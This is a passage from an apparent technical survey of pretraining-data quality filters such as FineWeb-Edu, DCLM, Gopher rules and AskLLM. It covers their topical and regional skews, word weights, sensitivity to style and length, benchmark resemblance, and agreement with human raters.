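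Geography mattered most for language identification. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about manufacturing equipment. But after the regressions accounted for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent under all four identifiers. Some of the pages were partly in another language, and in others, local names led the identifiers to mistake English for another language. Every page in the sample had already passed a fastText test for English, so the audit excludes any English pages that fastText rejected.

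### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM select

Those audits tested filters from the years of GPT-3 and LLaMA. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 of its documents with 50,000 from FineWeb, the dataset it was selected from. They converted the documents to embeddings, found the 100 densest clusters and had Llama 3.1 name the topics. Education, teaching, history, culture and politics took up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, finance, law, film and theater, travel and real estate took up a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the clusters came from a projection onto two dimensions. WebOrganizer, the classifier that *Olmo 3* uses to sort pages by topic, allows finer counts. Still, the comparison shows that these filters disagree about law, since the Wikipedia perplexity filter in its strict setting kept legal sites more often than any other kind,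 at 24%.

Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on each corpus predict text from other sources, including sections of Wikipedia that cover different subjects but share a format and editorial rules. On mathematics and logic, the FineWeb-Edu models had lower perplexity than the FineWeb models (9.9 versus 12.7), so the filter helped. Their perplexity was higher on arts and entertainment (19.0 versus 13.7) and on sports and recreation (14.7 versus 11.3). Since all the sections are encyclopedic prose, subject matter most likely explains why the filter's effect varied.

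The same test is relevant to the Gopher team's concern about dialects. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African-American English, a factor of 2.3, and from 99 to 192 on tweets in white-aligned English, a factor of 1.9. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having fewer informal pages of any kind, with a smaller additional loss for the dialect. The gap between the two groups was already large before filtering.

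FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's choose mostly different pages, which suggests that they measure different qualities. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) ran both classifiers over one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated high-quality, both chose only 1.15 million, or 10.1%. DCLM's classifier chose 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's chose, which is only about twice the rate expected by chance, since DCLM's chose roughly 11% of all text in a larger sample.

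Su and colleagues also listed the 1,000 websites with the most pages in each selection, and only 368 sites were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected 20,420 pages from TheFreeDictionary, an online dictionary, while DCLM's selected 4,847. DCLM's selected 64,831 pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, while FineWeb-Edu's selected 17,853. DCLM's also selected many pages from LiveJournal and a fan-fiction archive. These differences reflect FineWeb-Edu's rubric about schoolteaching and DCLM's reference set, which is full of questions and explanations.

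In a larger experiment, models trained on the two selections had similar averages over ten benchmarks, 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's and 58.4 for DCLM's, so the disagreement doesn't show that either classifier is bad. Su and colleagues concluded that each classifier misses many useful pages, and they combined several classifiers to find more of them. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to argue that a page has a single quality that both scores estimate accurately.

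### When a skew is an error

Even a perfect quality filter would keep more of some domains than of others if the domains differed in quality. Lucy and colleagues looked at 20 random pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion and online shopping. The low-scoring pages were mostly product names and specifications, and had probably relied on pictures that text extraction removes. A language model may lose little if such pages are filtered out. Ranking pages within each topic, as the Olmo 3 developers do, removes the skew between topics, but a developer who then keeps the same share of every topic may keep poor shopping pages in place of good legal ones.

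A researcher needs a separate measure of quality to call a skew an error. Examiners' marks provided one for the TOEFL essays, and peer review arguably provides one for scientific papers. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied the classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models to the Pile's sources. Wikipedia scored highest, followed by books and pages linked from Reddit. Biomedical papers, other academic papers and computer code scored near the bottom. The classifier's reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so the papers probably scored badly because they are unlike those sources.

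An audit can also measure how filtering affects a trained model. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, the older web corpus, with the same classifier at several thresholds. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and tested the models on questions from different domains. The table gives the change in performance, in percent, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages kept | Academic | Biomedical | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Average over all tasks |
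|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +6.4 | +6.1 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +2.5 |
| Best 84% | −0.3 | +3.7 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| Best 73% | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Best 46% | +0.8 | +1.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +0.7 |
| Worst 73% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −3.1 |

At the lightest setting, performance improved most on academic and biomedical questions, although academic and biomedical text had scored among the lowest. Those low scores belonged to papers in the Pile, whereas the filter was removing web pages from C4, so the experiment doesn't show that a model answers scientific questions better when scientific papers are removed from its training data. A likelier explanation is that the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 was mostly junk. Most of the academic gain disappeared at stricter settings, perhaps because the filter had begun to remove useful specialist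 pages, though some of the variation may be noise.

In the bottom row, Longpre and colleagues dropped the highest-scoring pages instead, and average performance fell, so high-scoring text does help. But the scores poorly predict which abilities will benefit. Books had some of the highest scores in the Pile, yet questions about books were the only group on which performance fell at every threshold.

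### Resemblance to test questions

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) tested how highly quality classifiers rank benchmark questions hidden in a web corpus. The test used 15 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects; 10 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems; and 10 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question, with its solution and any answer choices, became a separate document. Four classifiers ranked these 35 documents together with 99,965 pages from FineWeb, for a total of 100,000.

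DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked these questions high, though less consistently. The researchers' own classifier did not noticeably favor them. It imitates Llama 3.1's ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and these criteria do not mention teaching. The fourth classifier was an older fastText model used to filter data for the first OLMo.

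Godey and colleagues trace the differences to the training examples. An exam question with its solution has the same form as most of DCLM's positive examples and also fits FineWeb-Edu's rubric, so a page can score high with either classifier by resembling an exam.

Builders choose filters by benchmark results. If a classifier picks out exam-like pages, a model trained on them is likely to do better on exams, and the builders will conclude that the pages are high quality. "Quality" then partly means resemblance to the tests. Drawing that conclusion from the tests alone would be circular, and a filter chosen this way could discard text that is useful for things the tests don't cover.

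Resemblance could raise scores because the filter keeps leaked test questions, or because it keeps ordinary pages that are good preparation for the test. Leaks are more worrying. If a filter keeps the top 5% of pages and a leaked question is among them, that question becomes about 20 times as common in the training text as it was in the pool. Godey and colleagues estimate that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data for OLMo 2, which includes DCLM's corpus, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The estimate includes some false matches, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two datasets differ in other ways.

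However, leaks probably don't explain most of DCLM's advantage. Su and colleagues cite an analysis by the DCLM team in which the MMLU score rose after contaminated text was removed. FineWeb also contained more leaked MMLU material than DCLM's corpus, yet models trained on it did worse on MMLU. The remaining explanation is that DCLM has pages similar to the benchmark in subject and format. These are harder to object to, since a clear question with a worked solution may be good training text by any reasonable standard.

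Godey and colleagues also suggest that the classifiers that rank test questions highest make training most efficient. Four classifiers are not much evidence for a trend, and one of their experiments doesn't fit it well. They trained small models on several corpora and tested them on five other benchmarks. Models trained on the top 10% of pages under their own classifier scored close to those trained on FineWeb-Edu, even though that classifier doesn't rank test questions highly.

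### The same audit for written rules

Written rules also remove some kinds of pages more than others. In Lucy and colleagues' sample, the Gopher rules removed about 28% of pages overall, but 47% of those from fashion sites and only 19% of those from law firms. They removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 38% of illustrators', compared with 16% of counselors'. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

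Because the rules are separate tests, the researchers could count how many pages failed each one. Three tests accounted for most of the discarded pages, and a page could fail more than one.

| Rule | All pages failing | Fashion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.1% | 33% | 13% |
| Limits on repetition | 13.4% | 25% | 9% |
| At least two of eight common English words | 9.7% | 20% | 5% |

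The requirement that most words contain a letter caught 3.5% of pages, and none of the other rules caught much more than 1%, so the cause of the skew is fairly clear. A jeweler's page with a dozen photographs and forty words of captions is too short, and may not contain enough common words, such as *the* and *of*, to pass the word test. Someone building a filter can look at such pages and change the length limit if the captions are worth keeping, but a classifier that drops a third of home inspectors' pages has no comparable number to change.

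Rules can also be poor at telling good text from bad. Su and colleagues tested a pipeline that combined rules from C4 and Gopher with a perplexity filter. It removed 18.1% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Their totals imply that it removed 23.5% of all text, so by the classifier's standard it discarded good text almost as often as text in general. That standard is open to dispute, but Su and colleagues trusted it enough to stop applying the rules to pages that their classifiers rated highly.

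The original version of C4 used a still simpler rule, dropping any page that contained even one entry from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and found, as Gururangan and colleagues summarize it, that this kind of filtering disproportionately excludes text by and about minority groups. The Gopher team had avoided classifiers partly for fear of such an outcome, but C4's word list produced it without a classifier. Anyone can read the list and remove the words responsible, or leave the list out entirely, as Longpre and colleagues did in their baseline version of C4.

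## Inspecting a classifier and changing one property of a text at a time

Anyone can read DCLM's fastText classifier almost like C4's word list, because it has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, and researchers have published the largest weights. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has no such list, so the most direct way to find out what affects its scores is to change one property of a text, keep the rest the same and compare the scores.

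### The strongest words in DCLM's classifier

A fastText score depends on the average of the contributions from a page's words and word pairs. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated these contributions for single words. They entered one word at a time and subtracted the classifier's output for the negative label from its output for the positive one. They call the difference the word's influence. If *a*ᵢ is the influence of feature *i*, a page with *N* features gets a score *s* such that

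log( *s* / (1 − *s*) ) = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *N*

The table gives some of the strongest words in each direction.

| Raises the score | Influence | Lowers the score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | 620 | Posted | −450 |
| Additionally, | 600 | Post | −443 |
| assistant. | 567 | Comments | −377 |
| Generate | 537 | About | −341 |
| Question: | 448 | Re: | −310 |
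| ELI5 | 419 | More | −298 |
| AI | 403 | 2012 | −279 |

Someone who knew the reference set could have guessed many of the words on the left. ELI5 is the usual abbreviation for the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, and words like "Generate" and "assistant." are typical of the instructions in OpenHermes. The words on the right come from the labels and dates around blog and forum posts. Hardly any of the words name a topic. Even "Question:" (448) and "Questions" (−239) have opposite signs, presumably because the first introduces a question in the reference set and the second is often a menu item or a heading.

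How much one word matters depends on the length of the page and on the cut-off. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labeled web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, gives the cut-off for DCLM's published corpus as 0.01811. This is surprisingly low. At the cut-off, the classifier puts the chance that a page came from the reference set at under 2%, and the page's features have an average influence of about −4. Suppose a page has 1,000 features (roughly 500 words and 500 pairs) with an average of −4.5, which gives a score of 0.011. Adding a single "Why" would raise the average to −3.8 and the score to 0.021, so the filter would now keep the page. On a page ten times as long, the same word would raise the average by only 0.07. (This ignores the new word pairs.)

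Word pairs are harder to inspect because fastText hashes them into a limited number of buckets, and unrelated pairs in the same bucket share a vector. One can still calculate what each pair contributes to a particular page's score, but not list the strongest pairs by name. Shum and colleagues left pairs out of their analysis because dropping them changed a fastText classifier's scores by less than 0.02. But a change that small can still decide whether a page passes when the cut-off itself is below 0.02. Li and colleagues found that adding pairs made DCLM's filter work better, so pairs do affect which pages it keeps.

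The list ranks words by their effect per occurrence. ELI5 is rare on the web, so common words with modest weights may well determine the outcome for more pages. Weights can also be hard to explain even when they are easy to read. Shum and colleagues trained a fastText classifier to recognize documents that stronger language models predict better than weaker ones do. Words that raise its score include "Tolkien", "MATLAB" and "Rhapsody", and "COVID-19" is among those that lower it most. It is hard to say why a mention of Tolkien should make a page better training text.

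### Scores without a word list

FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores a page from a transformer's embedding, in which the effect of each word depends on the words around it. A researcher can delete a word and see how the score changes, but the result holds only for that page. The training labels make the classifier harder to inspect, because it learned from Llama 3's scores but not from the justifications for them. From a low score alone, a researcher can't tell whether Llama 3 would also have scored the page low or the classifier predicted Llama 3's score wrongly.

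*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses a second model to break a classifier's internal activity into features that a person can often name. In a classifier of news topics, for example, one feature responds to sports statistics, and the paper's software shows how that feature relates to each predicted topic. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of a pretraining filter.

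*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) points out that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored only the first 512 tokens of each document, so any text after that has no effect on whether the filter keeps the document. The paper's own scorers process up to 8,192 tokens, which improved their performance by about 7 percentage points on average.

### The same pages in Wikipedia style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much a page's style affects its score. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, a large language model, rewrote 100,000 random documents from FineWeb in the style of a Wikipedia article. The prompt required the model to keep all the facts, add none, preserve names and dates, and stay within 10% of the original length. Because each page is compared with a version of itself, a difference in score can't come from a difference in subject,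 whereas it can in an audit.

They scored both versions with three rubric classifiers, one from FineWeb-Edu and two from the Nemotron-CC project. The Nemotron-CC classifiers use the same embedding model as FineWeb-Edu's but were trained on labels from other language models, Mixtral and Nemotron-4.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
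| Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron-4 labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

These averages are far below the usual threshold of 3, so the effect on filtering depends on how many pages cross it. According to the body of the paper, rewriting raised over 7% of pages from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3 under the Mixtral-labeled classifier, 6% under FineWeb-Edu's and 5% under the Nemotron-labeled one. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps less than 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Even at a threshold of 4, rewriting got about 1% of pages past FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider the worst result of the three at that threshold.

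The effect of rewriting varies widely across the paper's examples. A worksheet about binary code scored 4.17 before rewriting and 4.15 after, while a post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A review of a chocolate and rose tea opens with "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had". Its rewritten version has an encyclopedic heading and refers to the reviewer as "a user". The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so FineWeb-Edu's filter would have kept the rewritten version.

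Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains with an Nvidia classifier and took 20,000 pages from each. They then repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier to see whether this happened only with certain subjects. The average score rose after rewriting in every domain. In books and literature, about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored near or above the median of the originals. The scores of the original pages also differed by domain, with science among the highest.

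The experiment measures sensitivity to style, and a higher score is not necessarily a mistake. FineWeb-Edu's rubric mentions disorganized presentation, coherence and a clear, consistent writing style, so a page that becomes clearer should score somewhat higher. The tea review's new score is much harder to defend, because the rewritten review contains no more concepts from school curricula than the original.

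Rewriting may also have changed more than style. In the tea review, "yesterday" became "recently", and the worksheet gained a closing sentence recommending it to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some of the rewrites must be inaccurate and call their figures approximate. They also tried only one style and one rewriting model. Because they didn't compare these rewrites with Qwen's rewrites in another style, such as forum posts, the classifiers could be responding to Wikipedia's conventions or to the smooth prose of language models in general.

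A higher score might be correct if the goal is useful training text. *It's All Training* (2026), on models trained entirely on synthetic text, cites work by Maini and colleagues in which models memorized facts better from web pages rewritten for quality than from repeated originals. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any models, so they did not test whether the pages that newly passed would do harm. They did find that having a language model restyle a page can improve its chances of ending up in training data, and they warn that malicious actors could exploit this.

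They also checked the labels by having three master's students in a language-processing course rate the same 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's rubric. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a successor to the model that labeled FineWeb-Edu's training examples. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that many of the classifiers' faults come from the language model's labels.

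The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers chose pages whose score changed most after rewriting, then balanced the selection so that every Llama score was equally common. High scores are rare on the web, so a balanced sample contains unusually many of them, including some that are too high, and this alone would produce some gap. A constant gap would also be easy to fix by raising the threshold. The researchers report no comparison of the language model's scores for the original and rewritten versions of the same pages, which would be needed to tell whether the higher scores for Wikipedia style began with that model.

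### A preference for short texts

Length is easier to isolate than style because anyone can measure it. For example, the OpenOrca classifier preferred short texts, and this preference disappeared only when the negative examples were short too. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a revision of their paper on the data-quality illusion, reports that a classifier that used KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web pages, as its reference set did not prefer short texts.

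The paper describes the failed correction inconsistently. The text says that OpenOrca examples had to have a length of at least 500 or 700, while a figure caption says that long examples were filtered out. The correction that worked is limited because a builder has to know about an artifact before matching the positives and negatives on it, and Nait Saada and colleagues say that such unwanted features are not easy to find.

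fastText has another way of acquiring a length preference. Shum and colleagues noticed that the software adds an end marker to every training text and learns an influence for it like any other word. Since the score is an average, one marker counts for much more on a page of 50 words than on a page of 5,000. If its influence is positive, short pages gain. They set it to zero in their own classifier.

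They also measured the pages that different filters select. Random pages from their pool averaged about 3,500 characters, DCLM's selection 2,500 and FineWeb-Edu's 5,100. DCLM's selection could be shorter because of the end marker or because of short answers in the reference set, and nobody has separated the two effects. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, so its selection must be longer either because very short pages score low or because of something about how long pages begin.

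Document length also affects other scoring methods. *MIRA* (2026) finds that both perplexity and the importance weights of Xie and colleagues vary strongly with length. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that some of its filters favor shorter documents, while the GPT-3-style classifier that Gururangan and colleagues built, whose reference set included books and Wikipedia, gave higher scores to longer articles. This difference would make sense if classifiers pick up the lengths typical of their positive examples.

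### Several named scores instead of one

Several groups have tried to make filters easier to interpret by replacing the single score with labels for separate properties. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to label documents for 18 properties, including writing quality, information density, educational value, commercial bias and the presence of personal data. The definitions of these properties run to about 8,000 words. A dataset builder can use the labels to select documents with, for example, strong reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal data.

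They used these labels to examine 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but even the top tier contained pure marketing, pages with little information and incomplete documents. A single score can hide such faults because a page's strengths can offset a weakness.

Named properties help explain a filter's decision. If a filter drops a page for heavy commercial bias, a person can read the page and dispute the label, whereas it isn't clear what it would mean to dispute an educational score of 2.4. But these properties don't explain how the model arrived at the label. In that respect, propella-1 is no easier to interpret than FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and its smallest version, with 600 million parameters, is more than five times as large as that classifier.

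A label also may not measure the property it is named after. Idahl and colleagues compared their models' labels for 3,000 documents with those of Gemini-3-Pro, a large commercial model. The best version scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. They had no human labels for comparison, and they concede that their models and Gemini may share biases. They had not tested whether filtering by these properties produces better language models.

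The problem is clearest for factual accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince et al., 2026) trained a model to give texts six educational scores, including one for accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts on each criterion, and the model was trained so that the difference between two texts' scores predicts which one GPT-4.1-mini would prefer. For most criteria, the prompt told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard length, a sensible precaution given what the classifier trained on OpenOrca learned. The best version of the scoring model predicted 91.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's choices correctly on average. But the scoring model sees at most 512 tokens and can't look anything up, so it probably also gives high accuracy scores to text that only sounds accurate.

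Style could affect scores for named properties in the same way. *It's All Training* used propella-1 to compare its own corpus, which language models generated from Wikipedia articles, with other training corpora. The synthetic corpus scored much higher on educational value and reasoning. The paper attributes part of the reasoning score to the explicit chains of reasoning in the text. The higher educational value score might reflect better teaching material or a more encyclopedic style. Repeating the Wikipedia experiment with propella-1 would help distinguish between these explanations.

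Several scores are also less informative if they are correlated. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one model of 300 million parameters to imitate nine scores from GPT-4o, and describes the scores as highly independent. Some pairs are nearly uncorrelated, such as writing and practical helpfulness (0.01). But writing and coherence have a correlation of 0.69, as do knowledge and reasoning. Within each of these pairs, one score accounts for nearly half the variation in the other, so the two may be measuring nearly the same thing.

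CuraWeb also shows that combining scores can again obscure the reason for a decision. Li, Zhou and colleagues first apply separate cut-offs for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. They remove any page that falls below one of these cut-offs, and they can tell which one it failed. This step reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Later they add up the scores for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning, drop pages with a low total, and combine the total with a measure of diversity to decide how often to sample each remaining page. Because the total is a single number, a strong score on one property can hide a weak score on another.

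*Essential-Web v1.0* makes more of its selection easy to interpret, because it defines subsets of the web by conditions on labels, such as a list of accepted document types that includes tutorials and academic writing. One of these filters selects 235 million medical documents. A stricter version also applies DCLM's cut-off of 0.01811 to each document's fastText score, which leaves 81.2 million. The other 154 million are removed only because their scores are too low, and explaining those scores further requires examining the influence of individual words.

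## Do the scores agree with people, and does agreement matter?

Researchers can compare a filter's scores with people's judgments of the same pages instead of trying to explain the scores. Even if the filter ranks pages as human raters do, it won't necessarily produce a better language model. A model learns from billions of pages together, and a collection of pages that raters judged good one at a time may be too uniform or lack something the model needs.

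### What DCLM's raters considered useful

For DCLM, Li and colleagues tested whether the scores agree with people and whether that agreement matters. They asked 16 AI graduate students and professors which of 499 random documents from their pool would make good training text. They referred the raters to a list of the benchmark tasks and told them to consider whether a page would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything harmful. The examples included a recipe for noodles with shiitake mushrooms, labeled good, and a page advertising a radio show about 1980s rock, labeled bad.

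Three people labeled each document, and the majority label was final. Pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement between two raters, so even experts with shared instructions agreed only loosely on which text was useful.

To compare filters with these labels, Li and colleagues used ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two good documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The good document has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. A filter that scored at random would get 50%. The measure depends only on the ranking, so it requires no cut-off.

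Li and colleagues then used each filter to keep roughly the top 15% of the pool and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. They tested the models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%.

AskLLM agreed best with the raters. This filter prompts a language model (here Mistral-7B-Instruct) to judge whether a page is suitable for pretraining and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Its ROC-AUC was about 82%, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5% on CORE, while several fastText classifiers produced models that scored above 31%. The fastText classifiers that produced the best and worst models both had a ROC-AUC of about 73%, so a builder could not have used agreement with people to choose between them.

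Results on individual tasks were no clearer. Filters that agreed more with the raters tended to produce models that did better on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and worse on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. In both cases agreement explained less than 30% of the variation between models, and on most other tasks there was no visible relationship.

AskLLM's agreement with the raters may be high because its prompt and their instructions contain much the same criteria. Under the prompt's criteria, a page should contain useful facts, teach how to carry out open-ended tasks such as writing letters, poems and emails, and be free from harmful content. The raters' instructions also give letters, poems and emails as examples. The 82% therefore shows that Mistral and the raters applied similar instructions in similar ways. It is weaker evidence of whether Mistral can recognize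 quality more generally.

Human judgment may still be useful for filtering. The raters saw only documents that had already passed written rules and deduplication, which had removed most of the obvious junk. AskLLM also helped a little. In another comparison at the same model size, the CORE score was 27.5 without a learned filter, 28.6 with AskLLM and 30.2 with DCLM's fastText filter.

Li and colleagues suspect that closer agreement with people did not help more because people choose text that is not diverse enough, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to exam-like pages. The raters knew which tasks the models would face, but they had no particular reason to favor such pages. If this is the cause, the mismatch is at least as much a reason to doubt the benchmarks as a measure of quality as to doubt the raters.

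### Agreement on a rubric

People agree more easily when the question is narrower. For *Judging Quality Across Languages*, fifteen people, mostly computer scientists from the researchers' own lab, used FineWeb-Edu's rubric to score 511 English documents for educational value. Some had misunderstood the task in a pilot despite the written guidelines, so the researchers held a training session before the scoring. Three people read each document, and at least two of them chose the same score, out of six possible scores, for 78.5% of the documents.

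The paper's small scorers, trained on language models' labels, ranked these documents much as the people had, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.74 when averaged over translations into 35 languages. These correlations probably overstate agreement on ordinary web pages, most of which belong near the bottom of the scale. The sample contained about 100 documents at each level from 0 to 4, and documents that differ a lot are easier to rank.

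Models trained on the pages that these scorers selected did better in most languages than models trained on pages selected by written rules, so scores can agree with people and also select useful training text. The paper also shows that labels can run higher than human scores without making the selected text worse for training. The labeling model Gemma 3 tended to score documents about a point higher than people did, while Llama 3.3 was closer to the human scores. Scorers trained on each model's labels were used to keep the top 30% of Spanish pages, and the language models trained on the two selections were similar in quality.

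That makes sense, because a constant gap, like the one the 2026 relabeling of educational scores may have found, doesn't change which pages are in the top 30%. The selection depends only on how the pages are ranked, and Gemma's and Llama's rankings agreed with people's about equally well. The experiment therefore can't show whether a scorer whose ranking was closer to people's would have produced a better model.

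### Training on text that people rated highly

Another way to test whether human judgment predicts useful training text is to compare whole corpora instead of filters. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) did this for Basque in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* They picked 33 websites with good Basque text, mostly news, and wrote a separate extraction program for them instead of using a general-purpose one. They compared the resulting corpus, EusCrawl, with the Basque parts of CC100 and mC4, two public corpora that are automatically filtered versions of Common Crawl. EusCrawl is about as large as the Basque part of CC100.

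Native speakers judged 100 random documents from each of the three corpora without knowing which corpus each came from. They checked for the wrong language, nonstandard Basque, gaps, leftover menus and empty content, and then said whether the document would be good to have in a corpus. Most of the faulty documents in EusCrawl were very short Wikipedia articles written from a template, such as a two-sentence entry on a genus of lizards.

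Artetxe and colleagues then trained a RoBERTa model on each corpus, and on Basque Wikipedia alone. RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words, and has to be trained further on each task before testing. The five tasks were classifying headlines by topic, detecting sentiment, detecting attitudes to vaccines, finding names and answering questions.

| Corpus | Tokens | Documents rated high-quality | Average score on five tasks |
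|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| CC100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

CC100 is the fairest comparison because of its size, and it did slightly better than EusCrawl with less than half the share of highly rated documents. Artetxe and colleagues think that size and domain matter more than quality. The sentiment and vaccine tasks consist of tweets, which are unlike EusCrawl's news. Without those two tasks, the averages are 65.9 for EusCrawl, 65.7 for CC100 and 65.5 for mC4. Domain can explain why EusCrawl came last of the three, but better-rated text still brought no real benefit on the remaining tasks.

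Unlike in current practice, each model went over EusCrawl roughly 300 times, because the paper's settings had it process about 131 billion tokens. When text is this scarce, a further page of mediocre Basque may be worth more than a similar page of English. Still, the idea of collecting good text by hand remains in use. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a later open language model for Basque, describes a training corpus chosen for quality over quantity that includes an updated EusCrawl.

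In a later, larger study, *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) hired two professional linguists for each of 11 European languages to rate 200 random paragraphs from every available corpus. The five ratings, from worst to best, were text in the wrong language, text not made up of sentences, text only partly made up of sentences, text with small mistakes, and publishable text. Exact agreement between the two linguists ranged from 47.5% for Montenegrin to 86.5% for Bosnian. They disagreed most often over whether a paragraph was publishable or had small mistakes.

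To see whether the ratings mattered, van Noord and colleagues continued training XLM-R, a multilingual model of the same general type as RoBERTa, on each corpus. They tested the resulting models in five languages on four tasks: labeling parts of speech, finding names, and two tasks involving reasoning and comprehension. The last column of the table gives each corpus's average rank, where 1 is best. The ranking also included the original XLM-R and a model trained on all four corpora combined.

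| Corpus | Paragraphs rated publishable or nearly so | Average rank of trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

OSCAR, which the linguists rated almost as highly as MaCoCu, produced the worst models. It was usually the smallest corpus, and in Slovenian the training run repeated it 96 times. So van Noord and colleagues also compared the models after a fifth of the training, when repetition should matter less. At that point, OSCAR's models were about as good as those trained on MaCoCu and mC4, but CC100's were still the best.

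CC100's win is hard to interpret because XLM-R was originally trained on CC100. Van Noord and colleagues had expected this to make no difference or to put CC100 at a slight disadvantage, since the model had already seen the text. But CC100 beat even the combined corpus, which contained all of CC100, and they now suspect that the earlier exposure helped. The comparison between MaCoCu and mC4 avoids this problem. After the shorter training, the two performed similarly, although the linguists had found serious faults in far more of mC4.

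Both studies are weak evidence about today's filters. The models were small and of an older type that does not generate text, and further training on each task can hide differences between them. Both teams say that quality could matter more for generation. The corpora also differ in source, size and subject matter, not just in their ratings. Comparing filters on a single pool would avoid this problem.

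More recently, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) trained generative models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each in *HPLT 3.0*. Their corpus covers almost 200 languages, and they score every document using written rules about length, odd characters and the share of text in the right language. For Spanish, they trained one model on the highest-scoring text, one on the lowest-scoring and one on a random sample. The lowest-scoring text gave a clearly worse model, but the highest-scoring text gave no clear improvement over the random sample. The pattern in French was similar. Oepen and colleagues think the highest-scoring text may have been too uniform.

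They also had speakers of 23 languages inspect samples of the corpus for faults, including "unnatural" text such as lists of keywords for search engines. One Czech rater marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1%. When raters differ this much, a filter's agreement with people depends largely on which raters the researchers ask.

### Repetitive boilerplate

Agreement seems more likely on faults that people can recognize even in a language they don't read, such as the price lists, log files and columns of dates in BREAD, the boilerplate benchmark from Caswell and colleagues. Its documents come from MADLAD-400, a multilingual web corpus. When Oepen and colleagues compared MADLAD-400 with their own corpus and two others, it gave the best models.

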